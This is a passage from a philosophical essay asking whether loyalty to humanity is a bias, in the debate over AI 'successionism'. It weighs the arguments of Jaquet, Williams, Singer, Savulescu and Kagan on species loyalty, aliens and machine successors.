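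Layoffs would offer another test, because a company that closes a whole AI team dismisses people regardless of what they think about humanity. If those who then left AI work gradually lost their enthusiasm for AI successors, while colleagues who stayed in the field did not, that would be good evidence for Kulveit's explanation. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people may keep a comforting belief long after they stop needing it, and people who have just lost their jobs may become bitter about AI.

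The study would have to be large, because if one person in fifty welcomed AI successors, a survey of 1,000 people would include only about 20 of them, fewer than the 35 antinatalists in the British study. Researchers could recruit more at events like Faggella's, but people who attend may be keener or better informed than other successionists. Employees would also need to be sure that their employers would never see their answers.

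Even a study of successionists' motives would describe them only as a group. If it found that contempt for people had led 60% of them to their view, someone would still have to talk to an individual successionist to find out whether she was in that 60%.

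## Whether loyalty to humanity is a bias too

Wanting the future to stay human has causes, just as successionism does. Humans brought up the people who want it, and their ancestors survived by sticking together. Yet if a psychologist proved that contempt for people had led every successionist to the view, most readers would probably feel relieved and keep their own preference. Ngo complained that one could explain away worry about AI as easily as successionism, and someone could say the same of wanting humans to survive at all.

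### Humanity as a tribe

In *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021), François Jaquet tries to debunk the belief that humans matter more than other animals. He traces it to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour our own group. People notice which groups matter around them and sort individuals into insiders and outsiders. They treat the insiders better and come to believe that insiders deserve it.

People can favour their own group even when they know it was formed at random. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided people into two groups, told them the division was random, and asked them to share out money. Participants would accept less for their own group if this kept it further ahead of the other. People also seem to think of animals as outsiders. When British participants in a later study matched names with words, they linked animal words to French names more often than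 to English ones.

Jaquet gives two reasons not to trust moral beliefs that come from tribalism. Loyal groups did better than disloyal ones, so evolution would have favoured loyalty whether or not insiders really mattered more. Tribalism also produces racist beliefs, which are false. He concludes that the belief in human superiority is unjustified, though it might still be true.

His argument is about animals, but it extends easily to machines. Nearly everyone would want humans to keep the future whether or not they deserved it, so the popularity of that preference is no better evidence of what humans deserve than Clive's bitterness was.

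Evolution can't be the whole explanation, however. For most of history, the outsiders people feared were other humans, and there were no machine rivals. Children usually have to learn from parents, teachers or priests that a stranger on another continent is one of us. This complicates the comparison with racism, because people who care about all of humanity have had to overcome narrower loyalties. It doesn't make the preference for humanity better evidence, though, since successionist parents could teach their children something else.

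Jaquet also mentions that tribalism may be behind most people's belief that they owe more to their families and friends than to strangers. This is awkward for his argument, because if the belief is true, tribalism isn't always a bad guide, and loyalty to humanity might be more like love of one's family than like racism.

In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet offers another explanation for the belief that humans matter far more than animals. Most people who eat meat think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet their meals do that, and the belief eases their discomfort. Kulveit explains successionism among AI engineers in much the same way, so a meat-eater who finds his theory convincing should consider whether it also applies to her own belief.

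### Williams's defence

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to humanity didn't need to be evidence of anything. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), published after his death, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or insignificant. He therefore rejects both the old belief that humans have a special importance in the universe and the now common view that science has shown them to be insignificant. Humans are important to us, he thinks, and we can say so without claiming that they matter to the universe.

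Faggella, by contrast, urged his audience in New York to ask "the cosmic questions". Vox's reporter answered, much as Williams might have, that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans. But by that reasoning, the lives of conscious successors would be valuable to them too. If there is no cosmic point of view, neither machines nor humans can be preferable from it.

Williams doesn't think we need a deeper reason for favouring humans. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. A critic may ask why being human should count, and suggest that reason or culture is what matters. Williams asks why those should count. The critic could answer that we care about them, but we care about human beings too. Or the critic could answer that a world with reason and culture is simply better, which goes back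 to the cosmic point of view. Dietrich, who thinks our intelligence is worth preserving but we are not, would have to choose between these answers.

A misanthrope can avoid this trap, because he doesn't need a cosmic point of view to condemn cruelty. As Hettinger objects in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, people who side with other species also judge from a human point of view. Williams would partly agree, because he thinks concern for animals is a human disposition, which is why we call it humane.

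Williams also attacks a device that some utilitarians use to correct our biases, an imaginary observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu replied that he had left out happiness, which the observer would also share. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by recalling a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if doing so requires torturing one child to death. A sane person might feel the same about all the suffering in our world, however much joy came with it. But whether someone could bear to feel something is a poor test of whether it is worthwhile. A surgeon who felt every cut she made would have to stop operating, which would leave her patients worse off.

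### The benevolent aliens

Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive. If they want to eat us, we can fight them without debating anybody's rights. The choice is harder if they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they offer to manage ours. They would painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as peace requires. Some humans would collaborate with them and others would resist.

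In the last version, the aliens know our history well and conclude that our prejudices are "unreformable". They think that things will never improve in this part of the universe until someone removes us. This is very close to Dietrich's argument. Williams argues that people who accept only principles they could share with the aliens might have to agree with them, though he doesn't say that the aliens would be right. If such people felt reluctant to agree, they could not be sure that the reluctance wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left to ask then is "Which side are you on?"

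The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already have this loyalty but rarely need to mention it, because no other animal can argue with us on behalf of its own kind. He also mentions the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty.

He ends with a warning about self-hatred. He says that people who hope to justify every aspect of humanity's hold on the world before "a higher court" will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded or despise humanity because it always fails. This may describe some misanthropes, including those who condemn us for not letting all life on Earth flourish, but not someone who asks only that we stop keeping hens in cages, which a species could easily do. Wanting to improve ourselves doesn't have to come from hatred either, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016)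 point out in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*.

### Singer and the side that does right

Singer's answer to Williams's question, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He compares loyalty to one's species with the attitude of people who support their tribe, country or race, right or wrong. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary. But if removing us were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it.

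Williams tried to separate species loyalty from racism. When racists had to defend themselves, they rarely said just "he's black". They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false and convenient. People who favour humans don't usually need such excuses. Savulescu objects that a racist could drop the excuses too and appeal to plain loyalty. Grau replies that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, not how it might. That is a fair reading, but Savulescu's objection still matters, because a racist who appealed only to loyalty would be more honest but would treat black people no better. So the lack of excuses can't be what makes species loyalty acceptable, and Williams grants that it doesn't rule out prejudice.

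Whether loyalty to humanity is a bias depends largely on what the loyalty is for. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He explains this by saying that everybody has rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who would violate those rights are not as superior as they think.

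If he is right, people can resist a violent takeover without any special loyalty to humans, and an alien of good character would help them. But rights provide a much weaker objection to a voluntary decline like the one Shiller proposes. Someone who still thought such a decline would be terrible would need another reason, and loyalty to humanity is an obvious candidate.

### Savulescu and the gods

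In his reply to Williams, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", Savulescu says that what matters morally is being a person, a being with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness, and that species is arbitrary. At one point he seems to accept that personhood comes in degrees and that cleverer people have more of a right to live. He also says that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". He would still let humans fight aliens who tried to kill them, because self-interest can give people a reason to desert their moral duty. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether morality could justify the resistance.

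Most people would reject the idea that a clever person has more right to live than a slow one, and without that idea the gods' claim is much weaker. If the gods know more about ethics than we do, we should listen to them carefully, but it doesn't follow that we should let them replace us.

To show that species doesn't matter, Savulescu supposes that half of the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. He doubts that we would mind much. Grau agrees but concludes that we would go on calling them human, because the ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on what anyone is made of. By that standard, a robot that grew up in a family, went to school and worried about its exams might come to count as one of us, and loyalty to humanity would then cover it. It probably wouldn't cover a mind that had spent its whole existence designing chips in a data centre.

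Savulescu later took a milder view in a paper with Pugh and others. They return to the burning building and put a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kind alien in another. They think we must save the alien, and conclude that being a person matters far more than being human. If the human is a person too, they think it may be permissible to save the human first. They tentatively suggest that this is because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. But they think this history gives us only weak reasons to favor humans, which apply once we have met our stronger duties to all persons. Loyalty this weak might justify choosing humans over machines when their claims are otherwise equal, but it couldn't justify mistreating the machines.

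### Kagan and Superman

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that most of us are loyal to our species. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog post, reports a lecture in which he used the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks that Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that most people favour persons, human or not.

But most people would also refuse to farm a human whose mental disabilities were too severe for her to be a person in this sense. Jaquet takes this as proof that they do discriminate by species. Kagan answers with a view he calls modal personism, which also counts the fact that someone could have been a person in her favour. Jeff McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that the view covers only those who have lost the potential to become persons, and that extending it to those who still have that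 potential would lead to implausible conclusions about abortion and some animals. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, says that Kagan has misunderstood his argument.

Superman may also be too easy a case. He looks like a handsome American, grew up on a Kansas farm and works at a newspaper, so even a very tribal reader would count him as an insider. We might be less generous to the helpful aliens Williams imagines, whose faces seethe with what look like worms.

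If Kagan is right, though, humans would lose very little if species loyalty were debunked. Every human person would keep the strongest kind of moral protection, so it would be wrong to kill us to make room for machines. But machines that were persons would have the same protection. Someone who cared only about persons would have no reason to mind if humans peacefully died out and all the remaining persons were machines. Most people probably would mind, which suggests that they have some loyalty to humans.

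### When both feelings lose their authority

Suppose one person feels that AI should replace humans, another feels that humans should stay, and each can explain the other's feeling as a bias. Then neither feeling is evidence about who should have the future. The two people would have to argue about how much harm humans will do, how machines would behave and whether anyone could obtain consent.

A misanthrope might claim to be slightly more credible because he has apparently overcome the bias in humanity's favour, just as we tend to believe a man who testifies against his own brother despite having every reason not to. This claim would be stronger if he still thought of humanity as his group. Billig and Tajfel found that people will take sides over almost anything, and a successionist who calls other people dumb apes may have decided that his own side is clever people, or minds in general.

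### Whether a commitment can be debunked

Someone can also be loyal to humanity without treating that loyalty as evidence. Kahane's scheme debunks a belief by showing that it came from a process that doesn't track the truth. A friendship or an allegiance isn't true or false, so it can't be debunked this way.

Suppose a man learns at thirty that a hospital swapped him with another baby, and that Tom, whom he grew up with, isn't his biological brother. Without the mistake, he would have grown up devoted to somebody else. The discovery should make him less sure of his long-held belief that Tom is the funniest man in England, because he might well have thought the same of the other brother, but it gives him no reason to love Tom any less.

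"Humans deserve the future more than any machine could" is like the belief about Tom's jokes, while "I am on humanity's side" is more like the love. Williams could accept everything Jaquet says about tribes and still ask which side we are on. The loyalist's commitment is protected from the charge of bias, but it gives nobody else a reason to share it. If a machine asked her why humans should keep the future, she could only answer that she is on their side.

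People can still criticise commitments in other ways. Many rest on beliefs. If a woman follows a guru because she thinks he cured her mother, and he didn't, her devotion has lost its basis. A commitment's origin may matter as well. If she learns that he drove away her friends to make her depend on him, she may want to be rid of her devotion. Most people who learn that loyalty helped their ancestors survive don't feel tricked. Jaquet's explanation of why we rank ourselves above animals is more embarrassing, because it makes the ranking look like an excuse for eating them. Someone who accepted it might change her diet and still want humanity to survive.

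Savulescu objects that if our reasons depend on what we happen to care about, as Williams believed, then no attitude is ruled out, and parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to start. Grau replies that Williams allowed for people to come to care about new things through reasoning and imagination, so those parents might come to see what they were missing. But some people never do, and Williams's theory doesn't let us tell a contented racist that he has a reason to change, though we can still tell him that he is cruel.

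Pugh and colleagues set a stricter test. They think you may save your drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers, but you could not defend saving one stranger instead of two on the grounds that the one was of your race and the two were not. In their view, favouring someone is discrimination unless a valuable attachment justifies it. They admit that it is uncertain whether membership of the human species passes this test. So a commitment can survive debunking and still be wrong, and Singer's comparison with racism is best understood as a moral objection of this sort.

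### Whether hostility can claim the same exemption

A misanthrope might say that he has a commitment too, but to the other side. His hatred of people, like loyalty to them, isn't true or false. If Williams's resisters don't have to justify themselves by neutral standards, it seems unfair to ask him to.

Granting Dietrich the exemption would not help him much, because his premises are claims about what humans do and what machines would do, and those claims can still be debunked as well as refuted. If he replaced them with a declaration of allegiance, he would no longer have an argument.

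Hostility also doesn't permit us to abandon anyone, even though love sometimes permits us to help one person before another. If a man sees his worst enemy drowning by the pier, and nobody else is in danger, it would be wrong for him to let the enemy drown, however sincere his hatred. A commitment against humanity therefore couldn't justify ending humanity.

A successionist who loved machines would have a stronger case than one who hated people. An engineer who had lived with a robot for twenty years might have an attachment worth respecting, and she might be right to save that robot before one she had never met. But most successionists want successors that don't exist yet, so nobody shares a history with them. Even the engineer's love wouldn't entitle her to give the robot everyone else's future, just as a headmaster may not expel a pupil to make room for his own son.

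A low opinion of humanity also doesn't force anyone to give up their loyalty to it. Williams wrote that there were "many things to loathe about human beings", but that their sense of themselves as a species was not one of them. A mother may be certain that her son is guilty of murder, testify against him and want him kept in prison for as long as he is dangerous. She can still visit him every Sunday, and she wouldn't want a better-behaved son in his place.
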